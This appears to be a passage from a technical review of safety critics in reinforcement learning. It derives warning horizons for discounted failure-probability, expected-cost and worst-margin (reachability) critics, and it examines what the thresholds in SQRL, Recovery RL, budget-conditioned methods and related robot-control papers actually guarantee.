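For a threshold of 0.1, the bound allows these chances of failure:

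| Failure within | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | at most 10.3% | at most 29% |
| 6 steps | at most 10.6% | at most 85% |
| 10 steps | at most 11.1% | no limit |
| 100 steps | at most 27% | no limit |

No tighter bound is possible from the score alone, because an action that fails at step $n$ with probability $\varepsilon/\gamma^n$, and otherwise never fails, has a score of exactly $\varepsilon$.

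The limit disappears once $\gamma^n$ falls to $\varepsilon$, because the bound then reaches 1. Solving $\gamma^n = \varepsilon$ for $n$ gives the warning horizon:

$$n = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma}.$$

A failure that is certain to happen scores above the threshold if it is closer than this horizon and below it if it is further away. The horizon in whole steps is the formula's value rounded down, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 229 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6 steps at $\gamma = 0.7$. If the failure has only probability $p$, the horizon shrinks to $\ln(\varepsilon/p)/\ln\gamma$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.7$, a failure with a 50% chance exceeds the threshold only when it is at most 4 steps away.

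The same expression appears in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a safety value to bound the expected time to failure. Its critic receives a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a failure. Converted to the scale used here, its result is that the expected time to failure is at least $\ln Q/\ln\gamma$. Any action that passes the threshold therefore has an expected time to failure at least as long as the warning horizon, though this is a weak guarantee if the horizon is only six steps.

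A small risk that never goes away is the hardest case for a heavily discounted critic. Let a robot have a 1% chance of falling at every step, forever. At $\gamma = 0.7$ its score is

$$Q = \frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.99} \approx 0.023,$$

so a threshold of 0.1 never triggers. Yet the robot has a 99.3% chance of falling within 500 steps. With these settings, the critic would tolerate a steady risk of up to 4.8% per step.

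To get $H$ steps of warning at a threshold of $\varepsilon$, a designer needs a discount factor of $\gamma = \varepsilon^{1/H}$. For example, a threshold of 0.1 and a horizon of 100 steps require $\gamma \approx 0.977$. The horizon is measured in control steps, so doubling the controller's rate without changing $\gamma$ halves the warning time in seconds. Replacing $\gamma$ with its square root restores the original warning time.

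### SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), uses the discounted backup above for its safety critic. They describe the target as the "true probability" of failing, but also say the discount limits how far back the failure signal travels.

Training has two phases. In the first, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable and learns both a policy and the critic. In the second, it learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. Episodes from early policies make even cautious actions look dangerous, because reckless actions followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent episodes in which it had already screened the actions. During the first phase, they also favoured actions that scored just under the threshold, to gather data near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

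They tested SQRL in simulation on the lava task described earlier and on two robots:

- A four-legged robot, the Minitaur, first learned to run at 0.3 metres per second. It then had to run at 0.4, or on feet with 25% more friction, without falling.
- A five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube by a quarter turn and then by one and a half times as much, without dropping it.

In the second phase, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of cases. The Minitaur fell about 5% of the time at the higher speed, and about three times as often when trained with the same learning algorithm but no safety critic. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the algorithm without a safety critic turned the cube better. The comparison methods included one that penalises risk and several that optimise performance under bad outcomes. None of them changed only the target of SQRL's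 safety critic, so the results are stronger evidence for having a safety critic than for this choice of target.

The default settings were $\gamma = 0.7$ and a threshold of 0.1, with a warning horizon of 6 steps. A Minitaur episode lasted 500.

The discount also changes how to read the experiment in which the agent crossed the narrow bridge at a threshold of 0.2 and took the detour at 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues call 0.2 a "maximum failure probability". They list a discount factor of 0.65 for this task, so the warning horizon is 3.7 steps at a threshold of 0.2 and 7.0 steps at 0.05, in episodes of 30 steps. The critic scores a certain fall four steps ahead at $0.65^4$, or about 0.18, so the action leading to it is allowed at 0.2 but not at 0.05. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent on the bridge falls at most one time in five, since Srinivasan and colleagues report the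 route it took at each threshold and not how often it fell.

SQRL also comes with a theorem that the screened policy stays under the threshold, but the theorem again bounds the discounted probability of failure. The proof assumes a perfect critic. It also assumes that every step into failure has either zero probability or a probability above the threshold, which rules out a robot with a steady 1% risk per step.

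### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same backup to decide when their recovery policy takes over. Their critic's last layer is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without it, the network could output a probability of 1.3 or −0.2, and that error would then enter its training targets.

They also train two copies of the critic and use the higher of the two scores. This guards against one network underestimating a danger, but it pushes the scores upward. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) deliberately trains the critic to overestimate danger, so its output is a cautious score rather than a probability.

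In one task, a robot arm had to pull a red block out from among others without tipping any of them by 15 degrees or more. The critic first trained on 20,000 recorded transitions, 363 of them violations. Performance stayed good with as few as 1,000 transitions but fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy had no such training.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks: two open spaces with obstacles, a maze, the same kind of maze seen through camera images, and the block task with and without a moving obstacle. The arm of a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, also had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles, using only camera images. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations, averaged over ten runs per simulated task. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the physical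 robot, where each method had three runs. Four of the comparison methods used the same safety critic as Recovery RL and differed only in how they used it, so the gain over those methods comes from the separate recovery policy, not the prediction target.

Thananjeyan and colleagues list a discount factor and a threshold for each task, so readers can check what the thresholds meant. They don't list warning horizons, which can be calculated with the formula. "Model-based" recovery policies, unlike "model-free" ones, plan with a learned model of the robot's surroundings.

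| Task | Recovery policy | $\gamma$ | Threshold | Warning horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles 1 | both | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5.4 |
| Obstacles 2 | both | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| Maze | both | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Block | model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| Block | model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| Block, moving obstacle | model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| Block, moving obstacle | model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8.5 |
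| Maze from images | model-free | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5.3 |
| Maze from images | model-based | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5.9 |
| Surgical robot | model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

(For the model-free policy in the image maze, the paper prints the threshold as "0, 1". This looks like a misprint for 0.1, the value it lists for other methods on that task.)

The horizons run from 2.7 to 8.5 steps. At these discount factors, the threshold mainly limits the time to failure, and probability has a secondary influence. The maze threshold of 0.15 does not cap the chance of hitting a wall at 15%, because a collision that is certain to happen in three steps scores 0.125 and passes. It also gives less than half as much warning as the block task's threshold of 0.35, although it looks stricter. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both parameters to get the best ratio of successes to violations, not to set an acceptable level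 of risk.

A horizon of a few steps can be enough, because the critic checks every step and will detect a danger once it comes within the horizon. But the robot must still be able to escape at that point. In the two open spaces with obstacles, the agent's commands set its velocity almost directly, so it can turn away from a wall at the last moment. The car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour would need a horizon at least as long as its braking time.

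The paper's breakdown of violations is consistent with this concern but doesn't settle it. In the ordinary maze and the block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control for 83% to 98% of the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. They add that the count also attributes violations to the recovery policy when the critic detects danger too late, which is what a short horizon would cause. On the physical robot, by contrast, the recovery policy wasn't active for any of the violations.

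### Why the discount factors are so low

Thananjeyan and colleagues give a practical reason to avoid a very high discount factor $\gamma$. They plotted the critic for the navigation tasks at several values of $\gamma$. As they raised it, the critic's output began to rise farther from the obstacles, which gives earlier warning. At the highest value, the risk estimates "bleed too much" across the whole space of states and actions, making it hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

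Some of these predictions may be correct but unhelpful. The critic predicts failure under a particular policy, and these plots show its predictions after pre-training, before the agent had learned its task. An agent that wanders through a walled space will eventually hit something from almost anywhere, so its true failure probability is close to 1 almost everywhere. A low discount factor restores the contrast between states by giving little weight to most of the future. Evaluating a policy that tries to stay safe can also restore it, and the choice of policy is separate from the choice of discount.

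Low discount factors became common in this line of work. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adapts a critic with the same backup to robots whose mechanics have changed, for instance because a joint has lost power. Its default is $\gamma = 0.8$ with a threshold of 0.1, which gives a warning horizon of 10 steps. For two of the five tasks, the threshold is raised to 0.3, which cuts the horizon to 5. The same experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 for the task reward, so rewards far beyond the warning horizon still affect the agent's choices.

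### Critics from 2026

Higher discount factors can work, at least on simple problems. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* reports trials with 0.98 and 0.995 on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. Neither change significantly affected the return or the number of failures. With a threshold of 0.1, these discount factors would correspond to horizons of 114 and 459 steps.

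Li and colleagues use the now-standard discounted backup, sigmoid output and pair of critics, relying on the more pessimistic of the two. Their agent has to work out which task it faces while it acts, so its critic also takes the agent's current beliefs about the task as an input. They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a speed limit. Over three runs, it kept violations near zero, while a method that limited the expected cost reduced violations, but not to near zero. The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of prediction target contributed, because only their method replaced unsafe actions with those of a separate safety policy. The paper doesn't give a value for the safety discount factor, so readers can't calculate the critic's warning horizon.

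Another option is to make the time limit explicit. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure. They label each recorded state by checking the steps that follow it in the recording, then train the critic mainly as a classifier on those labels. Because the labels don't depend on the critic's own later estimates, the problem of surplus solutions doesn't arise. Subtracting the predicted probability of safety from 1 gives the probability of failure, $P(T \le H)$, so a threshold of 0.1 would mean a 10% chance of failure within $H$ steps. Ju and colleagues found that a longer horizon helped the critic catch more slow-developing failures, but made it harder to train and sometimes too cautious in unfamiliar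 conditions.

Even here the output is a probability only if the training data keep their natural proportions. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and fill a fixed share of every training batch with them. This helps the critic keep recognizing failures, but it also inflates the scores, although they argue that it helps to keep the critic calibrated. Suppose 1% of recorded states lead to a failure within $H$ steps, and the designer fills half of each batch with them. The classifier then learns odds that are 99 times too high, and a state with a true failure chance of 10% scores about 92%. Their training rule also gives less weight to more distant failures, which lowers the scores of the states that lead to them. To read the threshold as a probability, a designer has to undo both effects or compare the scores with how often failures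 follow in data that have not been rebalanced.

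## Predicting discounted expected cost

A cost critic's prediction includes every violation, while a failure-probability critic's prediction ignores any after the first. If a robot scrapes a wall, backs off and scrapes it again, both scrapes add to the cost. A hard scrape can also be assigned a higher cost than a light one.

### The cost backup

The cost critic uses the ordinary Bellman backup, which splits the discounted sum into the cost now and $\gamma$ times the sum from the next step on:

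$$Q(s,a) = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

The backup for discounted expected cost lacks the factor of $(1-c)$ that the failure-probability backup uses to exclude everything after a failure. The cost doesn't have to be 0 or 1, so the designer can measure it in joules or in micrometres of wear.

For $\gamma < 1$ the backup is a contraction, because the cost term cancels when one subtracts the backups of any two value functions. But if a step costs at most $c_{\max}$, the value can reach $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which can be well above 1, so the designer has to drop the sigmoid output layer or rescale the costs.

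When the cost is a failure indicator, its average at step $t$ is the probability that the system is in violation at that step. The value is therefore

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(\text{violation at step } t).$$

This sum does not indicate whether violations at different steps belong to the same episode or to different ones, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting a cost critic.

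### A budget on average cost

Cost critics usually serve a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

The average covers starting states as well as random outcomes, so a policy may exceed the budget from difficult starting states if it stays far enough below it from easy ones. Many algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

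A budget suits violations that are tolerable, repeatable and additive, such as gearbox wear, battery use or light contact between a gripper and a shelf. To check this, the designer can ask whether two certain scrapes are as bad as a 50% chance of four. If they are, as is roughly true when the only harm is worn paint, the expected sum is the right quantity to predict.

The main objection to budgets on expected cost is that they can permit unacceptable failures, such as collisions with pedestrians. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can violate the constraint in every episode and still meet its budget. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues worry in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy within budget can still have rare but catastrophic failures.

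A budget also gives strange results as a threshold for vetoing single actions. Suppose the budget is 2.5, $\gamma = 0.99$, and each violating step has a cost of 1. An action that causes a certain, immediate one-step collision and no later violations scores 1 and passes. An action that leads to a permanent violation starting 367 steps later scores above 2.5 and is vetoed.

### Equal costs, unequal chances of failure

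The expected number of violations is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1)\times\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1],$$

where $N$ is the number of violating steps in an episode. The first factor is the chance of any violation, and the second is the average number in the episodes that have some. A cost critic without discounting predicts only the product.

| Violations | Expected number | Chance of any violation |
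|---|---|---|
| 1, with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10, with probability 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 100% |
| 1,000 in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% |

Minimising expected cost can raise the chance of failure. A policy that commits one violation with probability 0.09 has a lower expected cost than a policy that commits ten violations with probability 0.01, but it fails in nine times as many episodes. A designer with logs of failed episodes can recover the probability of failure by dividing the expected cost by the average number of violations in those episodes.

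Without such logs, an undiscounted budget still implies something. $N$ is a whole number, so it is at least 1 whenever there is any violation. Its average is therefore at least the probability of a violation, which is a case of Markov's inequality:

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N], \qquad\text{and more generally}\qquad P(N \ge k) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{k}.$$

A budget of 0.1 expected violations therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 10%. A budget of 25 doesn't limit that chance, but it does mean that at most 25% of episodes can have 100 or more violations, and at most 5% can have 500 or more. These bounds hold only if each violating step has a cost of at least 1. If a light violation has a cost of only 0.2, an expected cost of 0.1 allows a 50% chance of one.

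### What a strict budget gives up

A designer who wants a failure probability of at most $\delta$ could thus set an undiscounted budget of $\delta$ expected violations. This budget is safe but stricter than necessary. With $\delta = 0.05$, it rules out the policy that commits ten violations with probability 0.01, even though that policy fails in only 1% of episodes.

Chen and colleagues bound the reward that this strictness can cost. Let $R_{\text{prob}}$ be the best reward under a limit of $\delta$ on the failure probability, and $R_{\text{cost}}$ the best reward under the budget of $\delta$ expected violations. In an episode of $T+1$ steps,

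$$R_{\text{cost}} \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{cost}} + \lambda^*\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

Here $\lambda^*$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the best reward rises as the permitted fraction of unsafe steps grows. The upper bound requires a policy class that can represent any policy. The gap is small when safety is easy to achieve. It also tends to shrink as $\delta$ falls, though $\lambda^*$ depends on $\delta$ and can grow.

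The cleanest experiment varied the weight on each kind of constraint in a navigation task with fixed penalties, with 500 test episodes per setting. At the same share of safe episodes, policies trained on the probability of staying safe earned more reward than policies with a cumulative constraint. In a second task, a simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 for the whole episode, with a target of 95% safe episodes. An unconstrained policy was safe in 84.3% of episodes, a policy with a cumulative constraint in 89.0%, and two versions trained directly on the probability in 93.3% and 95.3%.

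In the lander experiment, a policy that met a budget of 0.05 expected violations could not have an 11% failure rate, so the cumulative method either missed that budget or used a looser one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the training methods achieved than of the gap in the theorem.

### Converting an episode budget to a discounted one

Benchmarks usually state budgets without discounting, such as the limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode that Ji and colleagues used. A discounted critic needs the same budget in its own units. If violations occur at a steady rate, 25 per 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, and the discounted sum is

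$$\frac{0.025}{1-0.99} = 2.5.$$

This formula treats the task as endless, which makes almost no difference at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it gives 25, but the sum over 1,000 steps is only 15.8. The general conversion for an episode of $H$ steps is

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{H}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The steady rate is a strong assumption. The same 25 violations can have very different discounted costs:

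| Timing of the 25 violations | Discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|
| The first 25 steps | 22.2 |
| Spread evenly over the episode | 2.5 |
| The last 25 steps | 0.001 |

An agent can exploit this. If it satisfies the constraint for 368 steps and then violates it at each of the remaining 632, its discounted cost from the start is 2.47, which is within the converted budget of 2.5 despite 25 times the permitted number of violations. A designer who trains with a discounted budget should therefore still count violations without discounting when testing the policy.

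Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the conversion does to the bound on failure probability. They start from a budget of $\delta$ expected violations and convert it at a steady rate, by granting an allowance of $\delta/H$ at each step. A violation at the last step carries a weight of only $\gamma^{H-1}$, so in the worst case the discounted sum understates the count by that factor. Their result is

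$$P(\text{any violation}) \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{H(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H-1}}.$$

Without discounting, $\kappa = 1$ and the bound is again Markov's inequality. The humanoid robot in their experiments ran for 10 seconds at 50 steps per second, so $H = 500$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the bound on the failure probability is 6.5% at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the bound exceeds 100%. Dividing the allowance by $\kappa$ restores the 5% guarantee but makes the constraint much stricter.

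Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained on discounted costs. Constraining the failure probability directly tended to stall learning, which they attributed to sparse feedback, since each episode yields only one bit, safe or not. Their cost also rises smoothly as a safe robot approaches the boundary, so the robot gets feedback before any violation. A cost critic can therefore be easier to train even when the designer cares about the failure probability.

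### A threshold of exactly zero

A threshold of zero has the same meaning for any positive discount factor and any timing of violations. If every violation has a positive cost and everything else has zero cost, the discounted sum is zero for a future without violations and positive for any other, because discounting shrinks distant costs but never makes them zero.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to recover the sets of reachability analysis from an ordinary discounted sum. Their "travel cost", with its sign flipped to match the convention here, is positive inside a target set and zero outside it. They prove that, at any discount rate, the largest achievable total is positive exactly for the states from which some control can reach the target. The backup for this sum is a contraction, as is the standard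 discounted backup for the worst margin, but the latter can move the zero boundary. A later section covers versions that preserve the sign.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The system is deterministic and runs in continuous time. With randomness, any chance of failure, however small, would make the value positive.
- The target is an open set, meaning that it excludes its own boundary. A trajectory that enters an open set stays inside for a while and accumulates cost, whereas one that only touched a boundary for an instant would pay nothing.
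- The cost is bounded and changes at a limited rate as the state changes. This excludes a 0-or-1 indicator. In the experiments, the cost grows with depth inside the target.

For safety, we want to know whether every control leads to failure, so the agent minimises the cost instead of maximising it. Solanki and colleagues remark that their proofs carry over to this case, but this is true only if some control attains the minimum. For example, a cart that can move only left or right at full speed, and that fails anywhere off a single point, always fails because it can't stand still. But it can bring its cost arbitrarily close to zero by switching direction fast enough, so the infimum of the cost is zero even though failure is unavoidable. This can't happen with a finite set of actions and a fixed number of steps.

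A learned critic also has trouble with a threshold of exactly zero. In the paper's main test, a neural network learned the value for a point mass that accelerates left or right, with $\gamma \approx 0.951$ per step. Compared with a numerical solution on a grid, its average error was 0.0215 and its largest was 0.1006. The true value is zero throughout the region that can't reach the target, so any upward error there makes a safe state look dangerous. The researchers could not extract the zero contour directly even from the numerical solution, so they overlaid the contour from a classical method.

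Raising the threshold to allow for the error again limits how far ahead the critic can warn of a failure. Suppose a permanent violation costs 1 per unit of time, with the paper's discount rate of 1 and time step of 0.05. With a threshold equal to the average error, the critic would miss any failure more than about 77 steps away. The theorem applies at every discount factor, but a higher one makes distant failures easier to distinguish from noise.

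### Penalties large enough to enforce safety

A designer can subtract a penalty for failure from the reward and learn a single value function, with no separate cost critic. Oh and colleagues describe zero tolerance for failure as a limiting case of the constrained problem, with a budget of zero or an infinite cost. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite cost is enough under suitable conditions.

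The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and absorbing failure, with a single penalty $p$ on entering the failure set. A failure after $n$ steps therefore reduces a trajectory's return by $p\gamma^n$. If the penalty applied at every step after a failure, the total would be larger by the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ derived earlier. The theorem states that, under any sufficiently large finite penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever it can and achieves the same return as the best safe controller.

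An example shows how the required penalty depends on the discount. A robot can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a route that earns 1 per step for 50 steps and then ends in a crash. The crash route is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{50}.$$

For the robot to prefer safety, $p$ has to exceed 65 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and 1,930 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The lower $\gamma$ gives the later crash much less weight, so the penalty has to be larger. In a real task, the designer rarely knows how long a robot can go on collecting reward once a crash is unavoidable, and Massiani and colleagues say that computing the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible. Choosing a very large penalty to be sure it suffices can harm exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned.

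The guarantee can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can choose an amount of haste $a$ between 0 and 1, which earns a reward of $a$ and causes an immediate failure with probability $a^2$. If the penalty for failure is $p$, the agent gains on average whenever $0 < a < 1/p$, so under any finite penalty it does better by taking some risk than by taking none.

### Combining a first-violation critic with a budget

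A cost critic predicts the amount of future violation, but not how soon the first violation will occur. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) uses a separate signal for each. It trains a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample.

The paper calls its critic's output "reachability", but the critic is the discounted failure-probability critic and counts any step with a positive cost as a violation. It does not predict a margin. Its score $V(s)$ is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma_c^T]$, where $T$ is the step of the first violation within the episode.

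The agent's reward at each step includes a penalty equal to $V(s')$ times a multiplier, which rises when the actual, undiscounted cost of recent episodes exceeds the budget. The critic gives early warning of violations, and the episode costs show how many occurred and how severe they were.

The penalty does respond to repeated violations, because the agent pays it at every step. Let $D$ be the discounted number of future violations and $G$ the discounted sum of the critic's scores along the way, both using the reward's discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma_c < \gamma$, then

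$$D \;\le\; G \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma_c/\gamma}.$$

The lower bound holds because a violating state has a score of 1. For the upper bound, a violation adds at most $\gamma_c^j$ to the score $j$ steps earlier, and these contributions form a geometric series. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_c = 0.9$, the accumulated penalty is between 1 and 11 times the discounted count. With $\gamma_c = 0.98$, it can be up to 99 times the discounted count, so a longer warning horizon makes the penalty a less precise proxy for cost.

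The paper also replaces the first-violation critic with a discounted cost critic and leaves the rest of the method unchanged, which isolates the choice of target better than most comparisons do. When a car drove to goals among hazards, the cost critic led to lower returns and more violations. When a simple robot circled inside boundaries, returns were similar, but the cost critic led to more violations late in training. For a two-legged runner with a speed limit, the first-violation critic gave the lowest cost but earned somewhat less reward.

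Simsir and colleagues suggest that predicting the first violation helps most when the agent can see a hazard coming and steer around it. When a violation lasts for many steps, as speeding does, the summed cost is already a strong signal. Three tasks are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits what the two targets measure. All ten tasks in the paper's wider evaluation had costs of 0 or 1, so the experiments don't test how much harm comes from ignoring severity.

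### Spending a budget step by step

Using a budget to restrict single actions also requires keeping track of the cost already incurred. Suppose the critic predicts the discounted cost of taking an action and then behaving as carefully as possible, and the software allows any action that scores at most 2.5. A forbidden shortcut that costs 1 immediately and nothing later scores 1, so the software allows it at every step. An agent that takes the shortcut every time accumulates a discounted cost of 100.

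Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, make the remaining cost budget $\delta$ part of the state. Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost achievable from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the lowest achievable if the agent first takes action $a$. A state is safe for a given budget if $V^*(s) \le \delta$, and the agent may take only actions with $Q^*(s,a) \le \delta$. They call the method budget-conditioned reachability because the states and actions that meet these conditions play the role of the safe set in reachability methods, with a critic that predicts cost instead of the worst safety margin.

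In a deterministic system, the budget follows the spending exactly:

$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - c}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing the remainder by $\gamma$ expresses it in the units of the next step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 2.5 falls to about 1.52 after a violation that costs 1, and grows to about 2.53 after a step without a violation. The budget keeps growing as long as the agent avoids violations, which is how the agent with 632 late violations could stay within its discounted budget.

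This rule can fail when transitions are random. Suppose an action incurs no immediate cost but leads with probability 0.1 to a state where even the most careful behaviour incurs a cost of 5, and otherwise to a state with no further cost. Its score is $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, which is within a budget of 2.5. If the agent reaches the first state, however, its remaining budget is 2.53 and every available action leads to a cost of at least 5, so the rule permits none of them.

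The method's rule for random systems separates bad luck from avoidable spending:

$$\delta' = V^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The new budget is the unavoidable cost from the agent's next state plus the slack left from the last decision. In the example, the slack is 2.03, so the budget becomes 7.03 in the bad state and 2.03 in the good one, which still averages 2.53. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the initial budget is at least the lowest achievable average cost, the agent always has a permitted action, and any policy that uses only permitted actions meets the original budget on average. The guarantee assumes exact values of $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and individual episodes can still exceed the budget. The rule can also exclude policies that would have met the budget.

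A version of the method that learns only from fixed recordings stayed within budget on average in all three groups of simulated tasks, 38 tasks in total, with three random seeds and three budgets each. Its average cost as a share of the budget was 0.57 on 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 0.67 on eight tasks from a second robot simulator, and 0.81 on nine driving tasks. Of the four main comparison methods, only CAPS also stayed within budget on average in all three groups. The two earned similar rewards on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks the new method's normalised reward was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for CAPS.

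A final test used recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The learned policy completed 88% of its voyages, compared with 73% for CAPS. Its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for CAPS and 0.30 for the human crews. The method with the lowest rate, 0.11, completed no voyages.

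## Predicting the worst future margin

A cost critic adds up harm over time, whereas a reachability critic keeps only the worst moment. In a deterministic system, a threshold of zero on a correct reachability critic separates the states that lead to failure from the states that don't. Trained critics fall short of this, partly because the discount that makes training converge also shifts the boundary. The shift goes in the dangerous direction, towards calling doomed states safe. (A "doomed" state is one from which failure is certain, however far off it is.)

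### The max backup

If the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, each state has a single future. Let $\ell_t$ be the margin $t$ steps from now. The value of the current state is the largest margin in that future:

$$V = \max(\ell_0, \ell_1, \ell_2, \dots).$$

The largest number in a list is either the first number or the largest of the rest. The largest of the rest is the value of the next state, $V'$, so

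$$V = \max(\ell, V').$$

If the critic assumes the best possible later actions, $V'$ is the lowest score among the actions available in the next state.

The value is above zero exactly when at least one future margin is above zero, so its sign indicates whether the system will ever fail. A failure at any future time makes the value positive, so the value doesn't indicate when the failure will happen.

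The size of the value is a distance in the margin's units, not a probability. The milk carton won't spill at a value of $-0.4$ or $-0.05$, but $-0.05$ leaves less room for errors in the critic or in the robot's movements.

When a margin combines several quantities, its value no longer corresponds to a single physical distance. In the humanoid balance margin that Chen and colleagues use, $-0.5$ can mean that the robot's base is at 42.5 cm, halfway between the failure limit of 20 cm and the normal standing height of 65 cm. It can also mean that the robot is tilted 22.5 degrees, half of what the designers permit. These two states count as equally safe only because of how the designers scaled height and tilt.

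The max backup isn't a contraction. If two critics estimate the next state's value as 3 and 5 and the current margin is $-1$, their targets are still 3 and 5. As with the undiscounted failure probability, the backup equation therefore has extra solutions, all of them above the true value. For a robot that rests forever at a margin of $-1$, an estimate of $-5$ becomes $-1$ after one backup, but an estimate of 3 stays at 3.

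Starting with a low estimate therefore helps. If the first guess is each state's own margin, then after $k$ rounds the estimate is the worst margin over the next $k$ steps, and it rises towards the true value. Akametalu and colleagues point out that this fixed starting point rules out reusing the solution for one system to speed up the calculation for a similar one. With a neural network, starting low doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, because an overestimate at one state can spread to every state that leads to it.

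### A discount for the worst margin

The discounted backup given earlier comes from Fisac and colleagues, who made the max backup a contraction by mixing in the current margin:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\ell + \gamma \max(\ell, V').$$

If the random clock described earlier stops after this step, the worst margin is the current one. Otherwise, it is the larger of the current margin and the value of the next state.

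To prove the contraction, take any two value functions $V$ and $W$, and let $D$ be the largest gap between them at any state. The term $(1-\gamma)\ell$ appears in both targets and cancels, so the gap between the targets is

$$\gamma\,\bigl|\max(\ell,V')-\max(\ell,W')\bigr| \;\le\; \gamma\,|V'-W'| \;\le\; \gamma D.$$

The first inequality holds because taking the maximum of each value and $\ell$ never widens the gap between the two values. If both values are above $\ell$, the gap stays the same. If only one is below $\ell$, it rises to $\ell$ and the gap narrows. If both are below, the gap disappears. Choosing the lowest score among the next actions can't widen the largest gap either, so the proof also covers critics that assume the best later actions.

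Each round therefore multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution. For the resting robot, that solution is $-1$.

### How far ahead a threshold of zero can warn

Now let the margin be $-1$ for $N$ steps, after which the system fails for certain and stays at a margin of $+1$. The true value is $+1$ from the start. The discounted value is 1 at the failure and $-(1-\gamma)+\gamma = -1+2\gamma$ one step before it. Each further step back multiplies the distance above $-1$ by $\gamma$, so

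$$V = -1 + 2\gamma^N.$$

This falls below zero once $\gamma^N$ drops below one half, which takes about 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6,931 at $\gamma = 0.9999$.

| $\gamma$ | Value 50 steps before the failure | Longest warning at a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.99 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 692 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 6,931 steps |

The horizon also depends on the sizes of the margins. If the margin is $-m$ before the failure and $+f$ after it, the value is $-m+(m+f)\gamma^N$, and the value reaches zero at

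$$N = \frac{\ln\bigl(m/(m+f)\bigr)}{\ln\gamma}.$$

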